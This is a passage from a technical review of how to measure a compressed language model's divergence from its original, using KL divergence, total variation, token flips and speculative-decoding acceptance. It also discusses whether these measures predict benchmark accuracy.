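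For Change 1 this is 0.364 + 0.282 + 0.150 + 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.846. The following procedure achieves it. With probability 0.846, both samplers receive the same token, drawn in proportion to those five overlaps. Otherwise, the first sampler draws from what is left of P after removing the overlaps (some probability on A and B), and the second draws from what is left of Q (some on C, D and E).

Ordinary sampling produces much less agreement. Even two independent draws from the unmodified P match only 36% of the time. Giving both samplers the same random number doesn't always achieve the maximum. On the line of length 1 described earlier, they agree 89% of the time for Change 2, which is the best possible, but only 57% for Change 1, because most of the pieces have shifted along the line.

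The same sum governs speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. A cheap draft model proposes a token v drawn from Q, and the target model accepts it with probability min(1, P(v)/Q(v)). Averaged over the draft's proposals, the acceptance probability is Σ min(P, Q). Helcig and colleagues borrowed this quantity as a measure of fidelity. Their expected acceptance rate (EAR) is its average over N positions:

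EAR = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_v min(P_i(v), Q_i(v))

Felicio tested how well measurements on fixed text predict acceptance in speculative decoding with sampling. Across 43 pairs of target and draft models on GSM8K prompts, one minus the total variation under teacher forcing predicted the average acceptance probability with a mean relative error of 1.3% when the draft model was a compressed copy of the target and 1.0% when it was a smaller model from the same family.

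An EAR of 0.99 means that 1% of the probability has moved at an average position, so optimally coupled samplers would choose the same token 99% of the time. Whole answers can change more often than that. Even if total variation were at most 0.01 after every possible context, coupled samplers would only be guaranteed to produce identical 100-token answers at least 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The probability that the answer is correct could in principle change by up to 63 percentage points. Real changes are probably far smaller, but EAR alone can't establish that. The average may also hide rare large changes, because 99 unchanged positions and one with no overlap give the same EAR of 0.99.

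EAR also differs from top-1 agreement. Helcig and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a quantized version whose EAR was 0.99, using 6,531 tokens from the original model's greedy answers to 15 prompts. The top-1 tokens agreed at 98.1% of positions. The 124 differences were in synonyms, formatting and punctuation, and they reported that none changed a fact.

KL and EAR sometimes rank copies differently by how close they are to the original. Helcig and colleagues list one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a KL of 0.0020 and an EAR of 0.981, and another with a KL of 0.0039 and an EAR of 0.994. The first has about half the KL, but about three times as much probability has moved (0.019 compared with 0.006). This can happen when the second version's changes are larger but confined to fewer positions, because averaging KL over tokens gives large changes more weight.

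### The choice of text and tokens

A divergence depends on the text used to measure it as well as the two models being compared. Qamar and colleagues report that Mistral-7B in the Q4_K format had a total variation of 0.009 on PIQA and 0.015 on MMLU. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia text by default but also describes a version that scores only the model's responses. The prompt still serves as context, but its tokens don't count towards the average because the model never has to generate them.

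Researchers often keep only the most probable tokens, mainly to save space. The vocabulary of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 248,320 entries, and Nikolić and colleagues calculate that storing the full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes per position. A list of the top 60 tokens takes 480 bytes. For a million positions, the full distributions take roughly 500 gigabytes and the top-60 lists take less than half a gigabyte.

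What happens to the remaining tokens can matter a great deal. Suppose we keep only the top three tokens in the running example.

| Treatment of D and E | KL, Change 1 | KL, Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate (full calculation) | 0.080 | 0.0305 |
| Merged into one "other" token | 0.078 | 0.0305 |
| Dropped, with the rest rescaled to sum to one | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Dropped, without rescaling | 0.134 | 0.0305 |

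Rescaling reverses the order, making Change 2 look larger. Change 1 moved ten percentage points of probability from the top three tokens to D and E, but the rescaled probabilities don't show this shift. Without rescaling, the sum is too high because it omits the negative terms for D and E.

All three shortcuts appear in the literature. Felicio keeps 64 tokens and merges the rest, *GLASS* rescales, and Helcig and colleagues sum only over the top ten. A list of 64 tokens omits far less than this example does. Felicio found that KL over the full vocabulary was typically only 1.003 times the truncated value.

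Nikolić and colleagues rescale the probabilities of each model's own top 60 tokens, so a token on the reference model's list may be missing from the altered model's. Its probability there would then count as zero, making KL infinite, so they assign it a floor log-probability of −10 instead. A missing token with a probability of 1% in the reference model then adds about 0.054 nats to the KL. With a floor of −20 it would add about 0.154, so two studies with different floors could report different KL values for the same pair of models.

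Truncation can also lower EAR. If the sum runs over the top three tokens of P without rescaling, even an identical copy scores 0.95. The effect was small for Helcig and colleagues. One of their 8-bit versions of Llama scored 0.997, so the tokens outside the top ten held at most about 0.3% of the probability on their text. On more open-ended text, the omitted tokens could account for much of the 1% loss that a target of 0.99 allows.

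### Rounding errors in small KL values

KL is hard to compute accurately when two distributions are nearly the same. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, as 0.124 and −0.094 do in Change 2. For closer distributions, the remainder is so much smaller than the terms that rounding errors in them can be as large as the result.

In November 2026, Yang, Tang and colleagues measured this problem in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks (*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*). They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with six quantized copies on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. They computed KL with PyTorch's standard function, F.kl_div, in FP16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant digits, and checked the results against a more precise 64-bit calculation.

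| 8-bit copy | True mean KL | Error in FP16 | Tokens with negative KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 0.00045 | −19.0% | 30.2% |
| Plain rounding | 0.00178 | −4.4% | 12.3% |

The four copies with 3 or 4 bits had KL values between 0.10 and 0.99, and the function computed these to within about 0.1%. The errors therefore affect the copies closest to the original, where researchers are most likely to look for small differences.

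Replacing negative values with zero, the usual advice to PyTorch users, leaves the positive values just as inaccurate. Correcting the function's arithmetic still left the GPTQ copy's KL 16.5% too high, because rounding had already distorted the probabilities passed to the function. Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL directly from the logits with a formula that avoids the cancellation. A simpler remedy, running the same function in 32-bit arithmetic, gave a mean KL correct to within 0.1% for all six copies, although a few individual tokens still had negative values.

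Some settings cause worse errors. One option in F.kl_div averages over every entry in the vocabulary as well as every token of text. Dividing by about 152,000 entries made the result too small for FP16 to represent, so the function returned a KL of exactly zero for both 8-bit copies. Converting the logits from FP16 to BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits, changed the logits themselves and shifted the KL values by 31 to 124%, even with the accurate formula.

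These numerical errors sometimes have little practical effect. Yang and colleagues quantized each of the model's 28 layers separately to 8 bits and ranked the layers by the resulting KL. In FP16, F.kl_div gave a negative average for 24 of the layers, but the top four and top eight most sensitive layers were the same ones found with the correct values.

Running the same model in a different way changed some answers in the tests described earlier, and it also produces a nonzero KL. Yang and colleagues ran the unmodified model in BF16 twice, once generating token by token and once processing the whole text in a single pass. The KL between the two runs was 0.0011, more than twice the true value for the 8-bit GPTQ copy. Switching to a different attention routine raised it to 0.039. In FP16, the KL between token-by-token generation and a single pass was only 0.000018.

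## How many choices change for a given divergence

Someone who replaces a model with a compressed copy can often look up the copy's KL divergence from the original, but can rarely look up how many of its choices differ. Dutta and colleagues found that KL correlates with answer flips, but the correlation isn't enough to convert a KL of 0.02 nats into a number of flips. In October 2026 Felicio published a conversion for token flips and evidence that total variation is much easier to convert than KL.

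Felicio's 19 models have 1 to 72 billion parameters. The 802 altered copies cover nine kinds of perturbation: four quantization methods (plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ and KV-cache quantization), three pruning methods (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT), layer removal and random noise. Teacher forcing used five sets of fixed text. Four contain model-written answers, for example to GSM8K problems and MMLU questions, and the fifth contains Wikipedia prose.

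### Flips grow with the square root of KL

The greedy choice of token changes when a competing token's logit rises, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, studied this condition with a tiny perturbation, switching unmodified models between two 16-bit number formats. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the switch changed 59 of 100 greedy answers to GSM8K problems. At the step where the answers diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. At matched steps in the unchanged answers, the median gap was about 5.9. The numerical error accumulated inside the network did not distinguish the changed answers from the unchanged ones.

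Suppose the gaps near zero are evenly spread, with a share ρ of all positions per nat. If an intervention changes each gap by d nats, only positions with gaps smaller than d can flip, and these make up a share ρd of all positions. About half of these gaps widen instead of narrowing, so the flip rate is about ρd/2, which is proportional to d. With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.2, about 1% of positions flip.

Measured rates are close to the factor of one half. Across Felicio's copies, the change went against the leading token in a median of 50.4% of close cases. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examines 4-bit versions of LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in many positions of a text in parallel. Where the original model's margin was below 0.1, 47% of LLaDA's choices and 51% of Dream's flipped.

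KL grows faster. Let δ_v be the change in token v's logit. Substituting the softmax into the definition of KL gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = ln(Σ_v P(v) exp(δ_v)) − Σ_v P(v) δ_v

For small changes, the first term is approximately the average of δ plus half its variance, both weighted by P. The second term subtracts the average, which leaves

KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ ½ Var_P(δ)

Doubling every δ quadruples the variance. In the running example, raising B's logit by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.00106, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.00431. Total variation only about doubles, from 0.021 to 0.044.

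If flips grow in proportion to the perturbation and KL grows with its square, flips should grow with the square root of KL. Felicio fitted a power of KL to the flip rates of each model on each text and got exponents between 0.459 and 0.578, where 0.5 would be an exact square root. Larger gaps are rarer, which slows the growth in flips, but larger perturbations also let tokens ranked third or lower become the top choice, which roughly offsets the slowdown.

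Figures in *Perplexity*, part of the documentation for the llama.cpp engine, allow an independent check. Between the 6-bit and 2-bit versions of Llama 3 8B, KL on Wikipedia text rises 82-fold, from 0.0055 to 0.445, and the flip rate rises 7.3-fold, from 4.0% to 28.9%. If the flip rate grew exactly as the square root of KL, it would rise 9-fold. For Llama 2 7B, KL rises 52-fold and the flip rate 5.8-fold, compared with 7.2-fold for a square root. Both models imply an exponent of about 0.45, slightly below Felicio's range. Felicio's exponents were also lowest on ordinary prose, averaging 0.478.

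Halving the flips therefore requires cutting KL to about a quarter of its value, so improvements look larger in KL than in flips. Felicio compared ordinary 4-bit rounding of Gemma-3 with versions trained for that format. The training cut KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary rounding, but cut flips only to 55–77%.

### The same KL can mean different numbers of flips

The flip rate equals the square root of KL times a conversion factor, which Felicio found to range from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipped. For each of the nine models that Felicio scored on all four sets of model-written answers, the factor varied by 1.6 to 2.6 times across the sets, and the sets always ranked in the same order.

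Most of this variation comes from averaging. A reported KL is an average over tokens, and anyone converting it to flips takes the square root of that average. But flips depend on the size of the perturbation at each position, so the square root should be taken for each token before averaging. The order makes no difference if every token has the same KL, but it matters when a few tokens account for most of it.

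| | Spread out | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| KL of individual tokens | 0.01 at all 100 | 0.0625 at 16, zero at 84 |
| Average KL | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average of the tokens' square roots | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average total variation, at 0.47 times the row above | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Flips, at one per unit of total variation | about 5 | about 2 |

The multiplier 0.47 is Felicio's median, and it hardly varies between models and texts. Felicio writes J for the average of the square roots divided by the square root of the average, which is 1 for the spread-out text and 0.4 for the concentrated one. The conversion factor is then exactly the product of three ratios:

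flip rate / √KL = (flip rate / TV) × (TV / average √KL) × J

J accounts for 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion factor. The median of J is 0.38 on GSM8K, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for the divergence, and 0.75 on ordinary prose, where uncertainty is spread more evenly across tokens. Multiplying the three medians gives a conversion factor of about 0.18 for GSM8K (1.00 × 0.47 × 0.38) and 0.44 for prose (1.24 × 0.47 × 0.75).

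The llama.cpp factors for Wikipedia text, 0.47 for the 4-bit version of Llama 2 and 0.46 for that of Llama 3, are close to Felicio's measured median of 0.46 for ordinary prose. According to the same documentation, llama.cpp contributors conventionally test on Wikipedia text. Applying the Wikipedia factor to a KL measured on mathematics answers would predict more than twice as many flips as actually occur.

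### One flip per unit of total variation

Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the perturbation at every token, so it can be averaged without taking a root. Felicio divided each copy's flip rate by its average total variation. The median ratio over all 802 copies was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of tokens flipped, and no constant has to be fitted. The ratio was higher on less predictable text, with medians of 1.00 on GSM8K and 1.21 on ordinary prose.

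Felicio took every pair of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure would mislead a reader by giving the lower value to the copy with more flips.

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

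Within one report that uses a single model and text, KL is almost as good as total variation, but comparing KL values from different reports causes problems. Jensen-Shannon divergence hardly helps, because it also grows with the square of the perturbation. The factor that converts its square root to flips varied 3.6-fold between models and texts, compared with 4.0-fold for KL and 1.33-fold for total variation. Averaging the square root of each token's KL would work, but reports rarely include that figure.

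### The margin lemma

Total variation also sets a strict condition for a flip. Let A be the reference model's top-1 token and j the altered model's, and let the margin m be the gap in probability between the reference model's two leading tokens. Because j is the new leader, Q(j) is at least Q(A). Then

m ≤ P(A) − P(j) ≤ [P(A) − Q(A)] + [Q(j) − P(j)]

The left inequality holds because j ranks second or lower in P. The right one holds because its right side adds Q(j) − Q(A), which is not negative. The first bracket is the probability A loses, and the second is the probability j gains. Neither can exceed the total probability moved, so m ≤ 2·TV, and a flip requires total variation of at least half the margin. In the running example the margin is 0.20, so no change with total variation below 0.10 can displace A. Change 2, at 0.11, is just above this threshold. Felicio checked 2.76 million flipped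 positions and found no exception to the bound.

The lemma also limits the flip rate over a whole text. For any threshold h,

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2·TV/h

where F(h) is the share of positions with margins below h and TV is the average total variation. Positions with larger margins need a total variation of at least h/2 to flip, and the average limits how many of them can have that much. If TV is 0.01 and 5% of positions have margins below 0.2, at most 15% of tokens can flip. The observed ratio would suggest about 1%. Felicio's copies typically reached only 16% of the bound.

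So the lemma does not explain why the ratio is close to one. It allows far more flips, and it also allows none, since Change 1 has a total variation of 0.154 and keeps A in front. In the earlier near-tie, with A at 0.401 and B at 0.399, moving about 0.0024 of the probability was enough for a flip, a ratio of over 400 at that position. The ratio also does not follow from the fact that optimally coupled samplers disagree with a probability equal to the total variation, because greedy decoding does not draw tokens at random.

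Felicio's explanation starts with positions where only two tokens compete. At a log-probability margin g, the leader has probability s(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which rises from one half at a tie towards one. A small change d in the margin moves s′(g)·d of probability between the two tokens, where s′ is the slope of s. If margins are evenly spread at ρ per nat, summing over all margins gives ρd times the curve's total rise of one half. Average total variation is therefore ρd/2, which equals the flip rate calculated earlier.

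Real distributions differ from this case in two ways. Small margins are more common than large ones, which adds flips relative to total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which increases total variation but adds few flips. Both effects are stronger where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so they largely cancel. Felicio tested this explanation by adding independent random noise to the reference models' logits, choosing the amount to match each copy's KL. The simulation predicted each model's ratio on each text with a median error of 3.2%. Compression seems to produce a ratio near one because it disturbs logits much as random noise does.

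### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio then wrote down five predictions before eight of the 19 models generated a new set of text, solutions to Python programming tasks.

| Prediction for each model | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Between 0.76 and 1.29 flips per unit of total variation | 8 of 8 |
| Average total variation is 0.44 to 0.51 times the average square root of KL | 4 of 8 |
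| J predicts the conversion factor for KL to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of perturbation stays within 5.5% of a shared curve for KL | 0 of 8 |

The range for total variation was generous, and the actual ratios fell between 0.98 and 1.05. The last prediction was too strict, since only 38% of the original results would have met it. Even so, it failed substantially on code, where some kinds of perturbation were up to 43% off the shared curve. Pruning half of the weights with SparseGPT or Wanda spread the divergence over more tokens than other methods did, so KL understated the flips. On code, KL can therefore mislead even in a comparison between a pruned and a quantized copy of one model on one text. The 0.2% error rate for such comparisons comes from the original five bodies of text and may be too low for code.

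A further registered test used three models from outside the study, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Granite-3.3-8B. It included published quantized versions and quantized models running on the low-level routines that real deployments use. For these, the ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 in 37 of 38 cases, but other criteria failed. On code, the median ratio fell below the minimum of 0.99 for Mistral-Nemo (0.91) and, narrowly, for Granite (0.987). Felicio had also predicted that total variation could be used to predict flip rates on one text from those on another with a median error of at most 10%. Two models met this, with 9.5% and 9.8%, but Mistral-Nemo's error was 15.6%. Using KL instead gave errors of 34 to 53%. The 8-bit format FP8 remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced unusable logits.

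### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, the draft model proposes several tokens at a time, and the target model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the proposals up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected token and discards the rest, so disagreements between the two models slow generation.

Under sampling, total variation determines the acceptance probability, as described earlier. Under greedy decoding, as Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, explains, the target accepts a proposal only if it matches its own top-1 token, so what counts is the flip rate. If each proposal has the same independent chance α of acceptance and the draft proposes γ tokens at a time, each pass of the target produces on average

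(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias calculated in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). With five proposals, that is 3.7 tokens at α = 0.8 and 4.7 at α = 0.9.

Across Felicio's 43 pairs of target and draft models, total variation predicted the drafts' flip rates with an average error of about 4%, whether the draft was a compressed copy or a smaller model. Predictions from KL were off by 9 to 12% when the conversion factor was fitted to the same task, and by 17 to 44% when it was fitted to the target's full body of reference text.

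Predicting greedy acceptance from flip rates was harder. Assuming independent proposals overestimated acceptance for all 43 pairs, by a little over two percentage points on average, because disagreements cluster. Using the actual sequence of agreements and disagreements under teacher forcing reduced the error to about 1%.

Felicio repeated the test in the vLLM engine with two Qwen3 models as targets. Total variation predicted greedy acceptance with an average error of 1.1 to 2.4%. The error for KL was 2.5 to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18 to 22% on code. Under sampling, KL was more accurate than total variation on mathematics but far less accurate on code. Neither measure reliably identified the fastest draft model, because a quantized model's speed depends on more than its size.

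Developers have started to train draft models directly on total variation. Sharma found that this objective matched or beat several more complicated ones for refining an existing draft model, but was less suitable for training one from scratch. When a draft model gives almost no probability to a token the target model favours, total variation provides almost no signal to correct it, whereas KL provides a strong one. Adding a small KL component helped substantially.

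### Where the ratio breaks down

Khan and Tiwari tested the ratio on Laya, their small decision model. On questions like those in its training data, rounding the weights produced a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's figure, while deleting layers produced 0.07. Removing the top eight layers shrank log-probability margins to roughly a ninth of their size, much as a temperature of 9 would, but changed only 2.4% of decisions. In Felicio's language models, deleting layers caused only about 5% fewer flips than expected from their KL, so the effect of deletion seems to depend on the model.

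On public benchmark questions, which were unfamiliar to Laya, rounding produced 1.83 flips per unit. Khan and Tiwari suggest that near-ties explain this, but they did not test it separately. On those questions, 59% of the log-probability margins were below 1, compared with 4% on familiar questions. Felicio likewise attributes a higher ratio to a surplus of small margins.

The effect of temperature depends on whether it applies to one model or both. Felicio divided both models' logits by the same temperature, from 0.25 to 2, and the median ratio stayed between 1.01 and 1.11. If the temperature applies to only one model, total variation rises and no token flips, as in Change 1. When Du and colleagues sharpened the logits before choosing the top token, agreement between the two number formats did not change.

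Felicio's ratio also applies only to teacher forcing, so it doesn't predict how flips compound in free generation. It doesn't predict whether flips make the model worse either, as the two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B illustrated.

The ratio needs to be measured separately for fine-tuning and steering. Felicio warns against assuming it holds for fine-tuned models. It may not hold for steering either, because the derivation relies on changes that favour the leader and its rivals about equally often, while steering usually pushes in a chosen direction. In the running example, raising A's logit by 0.5 gives a total variation of 0.12 and cannot cause a flip. Raising B's by 0.52 gives almost the same total variation and puts B first. The number of flips per unit of total variation would be zero if every position responded like the first case and about eight if every position responded like the second.

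## Whether closeness to the original model predicts task quality

Benchmarking every compressed copy of a model is slow, so engineers often choose the copy with the lowest KL divergence from the original. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for models that reason at length before answering, a full evaluation of one copy took 23 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 to 86 for larger or newer ones. Measuring the copy's KL divergence took minutes and used 350 to 990 times less compute.

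The argument for using KL as a substitute has four premises:

- KL is much cheaper to measure than benchmark accuracy.
- KL is less noisy.
- Copies with lower KL tend to do better on benchmarks.
- This holds among the copies a user would seriously consider, and not only between good copies and badly damaged ones.

The figures above are strong evidence that KL takes fewer resources to measure. It is also highly repeatable. When Li and colleagues scored the same copy twice, they got exactly the same KL, and rebuilding a copy with a different random sample of tuning text changed its KL by only 0.5 to 1.6%. Imprecise arithmetic can undo this advantage. Yang and colleagues used KL to choose eight layers to protect from quantization, and running one PyTorch routine in BF16 made four of the choices wrong, which raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%.

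Whether lower KL means better task performance is harder to establish. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls KL a reliable proxy and argues that benchmarks are too noisy at 4 bits, where accuracy often falls only slightly. It cites Dutta and colleagues, among others, in support, but their correlation of 0.981 was between KL and answer flips. Flips include changes from wrong to right answers, so a measure can predict them very well without predicting accuracy.

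Li and colleagues measured accuracy on 44 pairs of quantized copies. KL put 36 pairs in the same order as accuracy did, compared with 32 for an older measure based on the error in each layer's output. Guessing would get about 22. However, the pairs included 3-bit copies, and some 3-bit methods reduced accuracy so much that almost any measure would detect the loss. AWQ, for example, cut Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy from 74.2% to 15.5%.

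### Copies close to the original

Nikolić and colleagues looked separately at the copies people are most likely to choose between. They collected 28 publicly released quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model, with about 2 to 10 bits per weight. For each version, they measured KL on Wikipedia text and averaged its scores on tests of programming, mathematics, instruction following and tool use. Devstral's average also included general knowledge, and neither average included refusal.

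The table gives the Spearman correlation between KL and average score, with the number of versions in brackets. A negative value means versions with lower KL tended to score higher.

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| KL above the cutoff | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |
| KL at or below the cutoff | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Score at least 99% of the original's | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |

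The cutoffs were 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Neither correlation below them was statistically significant, but Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoffs to get that result. They added the comparison in the last row to avoid this circularity, but it includes only versions with similar scores, which leaves little variation for KL to predict. When the researchers lowered the required score from 99% to 97.5% of the original's, the correlations became −0.55 and −0.47, both significant.

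The samples are also small. The 95% confidence intervals for the versions below the cutoffs run from −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and from −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral. A moderate relationship could therefore exist without showing up in these data.

Using ranks instead of probabilities did not help. Nikolić and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 measures, including several summaries of KL and perplexity, longer contexts, and KL on the model's responses. Top-1 agreement correlated with score at 0.70 and 0.86 over all versions, but at −0.04 and 0.25 below the cutoffs. None of the 14 measures correlated significantly with score below the cutoffs. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would give, because the measures rank versions of one model on one text in nearly the same order.

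KL was no better at predicting results on individual prompts. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, a version's KL was typically only 8 to 22% higher on prompts it failed than on prompts it passed. In five comparisons between two versions, looking only at prompts that exactly one of them passed, the version that passed had the lower KL only 42 to 49% of the time.

All four authors list an affiliation with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models and made 10 of the 28 Qwen versions. One of these has the highest average score of any Qwen version even though 15 others have lower KL, so the conclusion suits the company. Leaving out ByteShape's two versions below the Qwen cutoff changes the correlation there from 0.00 to about −0.28, which is still far from significant with 15 versions. The Devstral group below the cutoff contains no ByteShape versions. The main finding therefore doesn't depend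 on the company's products, although the correlation of 0.00 partly does.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by splitting a change in score into two parts. On a benchmark of N questions, the copy gets g questions right that the original got wrong, and l questions wrong that the original got right. The other questions contribute equally to both scores, so the score changes by (g − l)/N.

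Let the volume V = g + l be the total number of answer flips, and let the direction f = g/V be the share that are improvements. Then g = fV and l = (1 − f)V, which gives

score of copy = score of original + V(2f − 1)/N

The score falls if f is below one half and rises if f is above it. Here are two copies tested on 500 questions:

| | Gains | Losses | Volume | Direction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
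| Copy X | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0.40 | −0.8 points |
| Copy Y | 26 | 24 | 50 | 0.52 | +0.4 points |

Copy Y changes more than twice as many answers as Copy X and scores higher.

Below the cutoffs, KL correlated with volume at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with direction were −0.14 and −0.41, neither significant. Over all versions, the correlations with direction were −0.70 and −0.86. Throughout the range, KL thus predicts how many answers change, but it predicts whether the changes are harmful mainly when the damage is large.

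The identity is only arithmetic, so it doesn't explain why large changes are mostly harmful. A plausible reason is that large changes flip confident answers as well as nearly tied ones, and a good model's confident answers are right much more often than wrong. Small changes flip only the nearly tied answers, where gains and losses are about equally common.

### Accuracy that falls in proportion to KL

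Helcig and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about KL. They added random noise to the weights of six models at increasing strengths and tested each noisy copy on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. All the models kept their baseline accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Beyond that, accuracy fell, with mathematics and code more sensitive than retrieval. For copies near the original, they describe the fall as roughly linear:

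recovery ≈ 1 − α · KL

Recovery is the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. An identical copy has a KL of 0 and a recovery of 1, so benchmarking one compressed copy is enough to estimate the slope α. If a copy with a KL of 0.03 keeps 97% of the original's accuracy, α is 1. Keeping 99% then requires a KL of at most 0.01. Helcig and colleagues use this rule to decide how many bits a model needs without benchmarking every candidate.

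They require a task-lossless copy to keep at least 99% of the original's average benchmark accuracy, and a distribution-lossless copy to have an expected acceptance rate of about 0.99.

| Model | Task-lossless: bits per weight | Recovery | Distribution-lossless: bits per weight | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 100.3% | 5.70 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 99.6% | 4.98 | 100.3% |
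| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 99.1% | 5.19 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 99.1% | 6.55 | 99.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, the copy with fewer bits scored higher. Lower KL also did not mean higher recovery for two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B that Helcig and colleagues left unchanged. The QTIP copy has a KL of 0.0244 and a recovery of 99.9%, while the YAQA copy has a KL of 0.0150 and a recovery of 99.5%. Their results agree with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores do not follow KL closely among good copies.

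The disagreement is about which measurement to trust. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor guide to quality in this range. Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks a "blunt instrument" there and treat the differences in fidelity as real. They have some evidence for this. On GSM8K, the task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens than the original, while the distribution-lossless copy generated no more than the original. The task-lossless copy was slightly more accurate than the original (94.7% versus 94.1%), so measuring accuracy alone would miss the extra tokens.

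### How both findings could be true

Helcig and colleagues increased one kind of disturbance step by step and looked at the average trend. Nikolić and colleagues took versions from several publishers, made with different methods and tuning text, and tested whether KL ranks the individual versions correctly. An average trend can be real but too weak to rank individual versions.

A simple model illustrates this. Let m be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer. The model is right when m is positive. Suppose compression adds random noise with standard deviation d to m, and the noise is as likely to help as to hurt. As shown earlier, flips grow in proportion to d and KL to d². Gains and losses cancel if narrow successes and narrow failures are equally common. If narrow successes are somewhat more common, the density of questions near m = 0 rises with m at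 slope s. The expected loss of accuracy is then ½sd², so accuracy falls linearly with KL.

The table applies this model to 1,000 questions, with a density of 0.1 per nat at m = 0 and a slope of 0.05. The first row has d = 0.2, and d doubles in each later row.

| KL relative to first row | Expected flips | Expected change in correct answers | Random variation (standard deviation) | Chance that the copy outscores the original |
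|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −1 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 32 | −4 | 6 | 24% |
| 16 | 64 | −16 | 8 | 2% |

At low KL, which copy scores higher is largely a matter of chance, even though every copy is slightly worse than the original on average. Larger benchmarks help, but very small differences are still impractical to detect. Suppose α is 1, the original scores 75%, and two copies have KL values of 0.010 and 0.012. Their expected scores differ by 0.15 points. If 5% of answers flip between them, detecting that difference reliably would take about 137,000 questions by Singh's formula.

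Noise may not be the whole explanation. Accuracy could also fall faster with KL for some compression methods than for others, in which case KL would misorder copies made by different methods no matter how many questions the benchmark had. To tell which explanation holds, researchers would need to test several copies from each method at each level of KL, on enough questions to measure each method's slope. If the slopes matched, KL would be a sound proxy for expected accuracy.

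Some evidence suggests that KL is useful for improving copies with measurable damage. Li and colleagues used a simple search algorithm, with KL as its score, to choose a 4-bit quantization procedure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The resulting copy averaged 78.9%, compared with 77.7% for the best published procedure and 79.8% for the original. The copy from the published procedure had lost about 2.6% of the original's accuracy, so it was outside the 99% band in which Nikolić and colleagues found no correlation.

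### The same divergence with different damage

Felicio's comparison of two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B is the clearest evidence that slopes can differ between methods. Both copies had a KL of 0.10 nats on GSM8K, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8, so no single value of α fits both. Top-1 agreement would not distinguish them either.

A KL of 0.10 is above both cutoffs that Nikolić and colleagues used, in the range where KL predicted the scores of quantized models well. Their result for damaged models may therefore not extend to pruning. Felicio does not explain the gap. Perhaps the flips fell on different kinds of token, since replacing a connecting word usually leaves a calculation intact and replacing a digit does not. One pair of copies on one benchmark is enough to prove that such cases exist, but not to estimate how common they are.

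KL can also miss failures that appear only when a model writes long answers itself. An AI agent working in the *QDA* system tuned a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on text written by the original model, which lowered KL by 30%. When the tuned copy wrote full answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 reached the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most of the 12 were programming answers stuck in repeated debugging steps. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers reached the limit before tuning, so the tuning may not have caused the loops. But the lower KL did not reveal them, because under teacher forcing a copy never continues from its own mistakes.

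### Paired tests of degradation

A benchmark may show whether a copy is worse even if KL cannot, provided the comparison uses the individual answers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* why the usual method of comparing averages is inefficient. That method calculates an error margin for each model's accuracy as if the two models had answered different questions. But they answer the same ones, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference.

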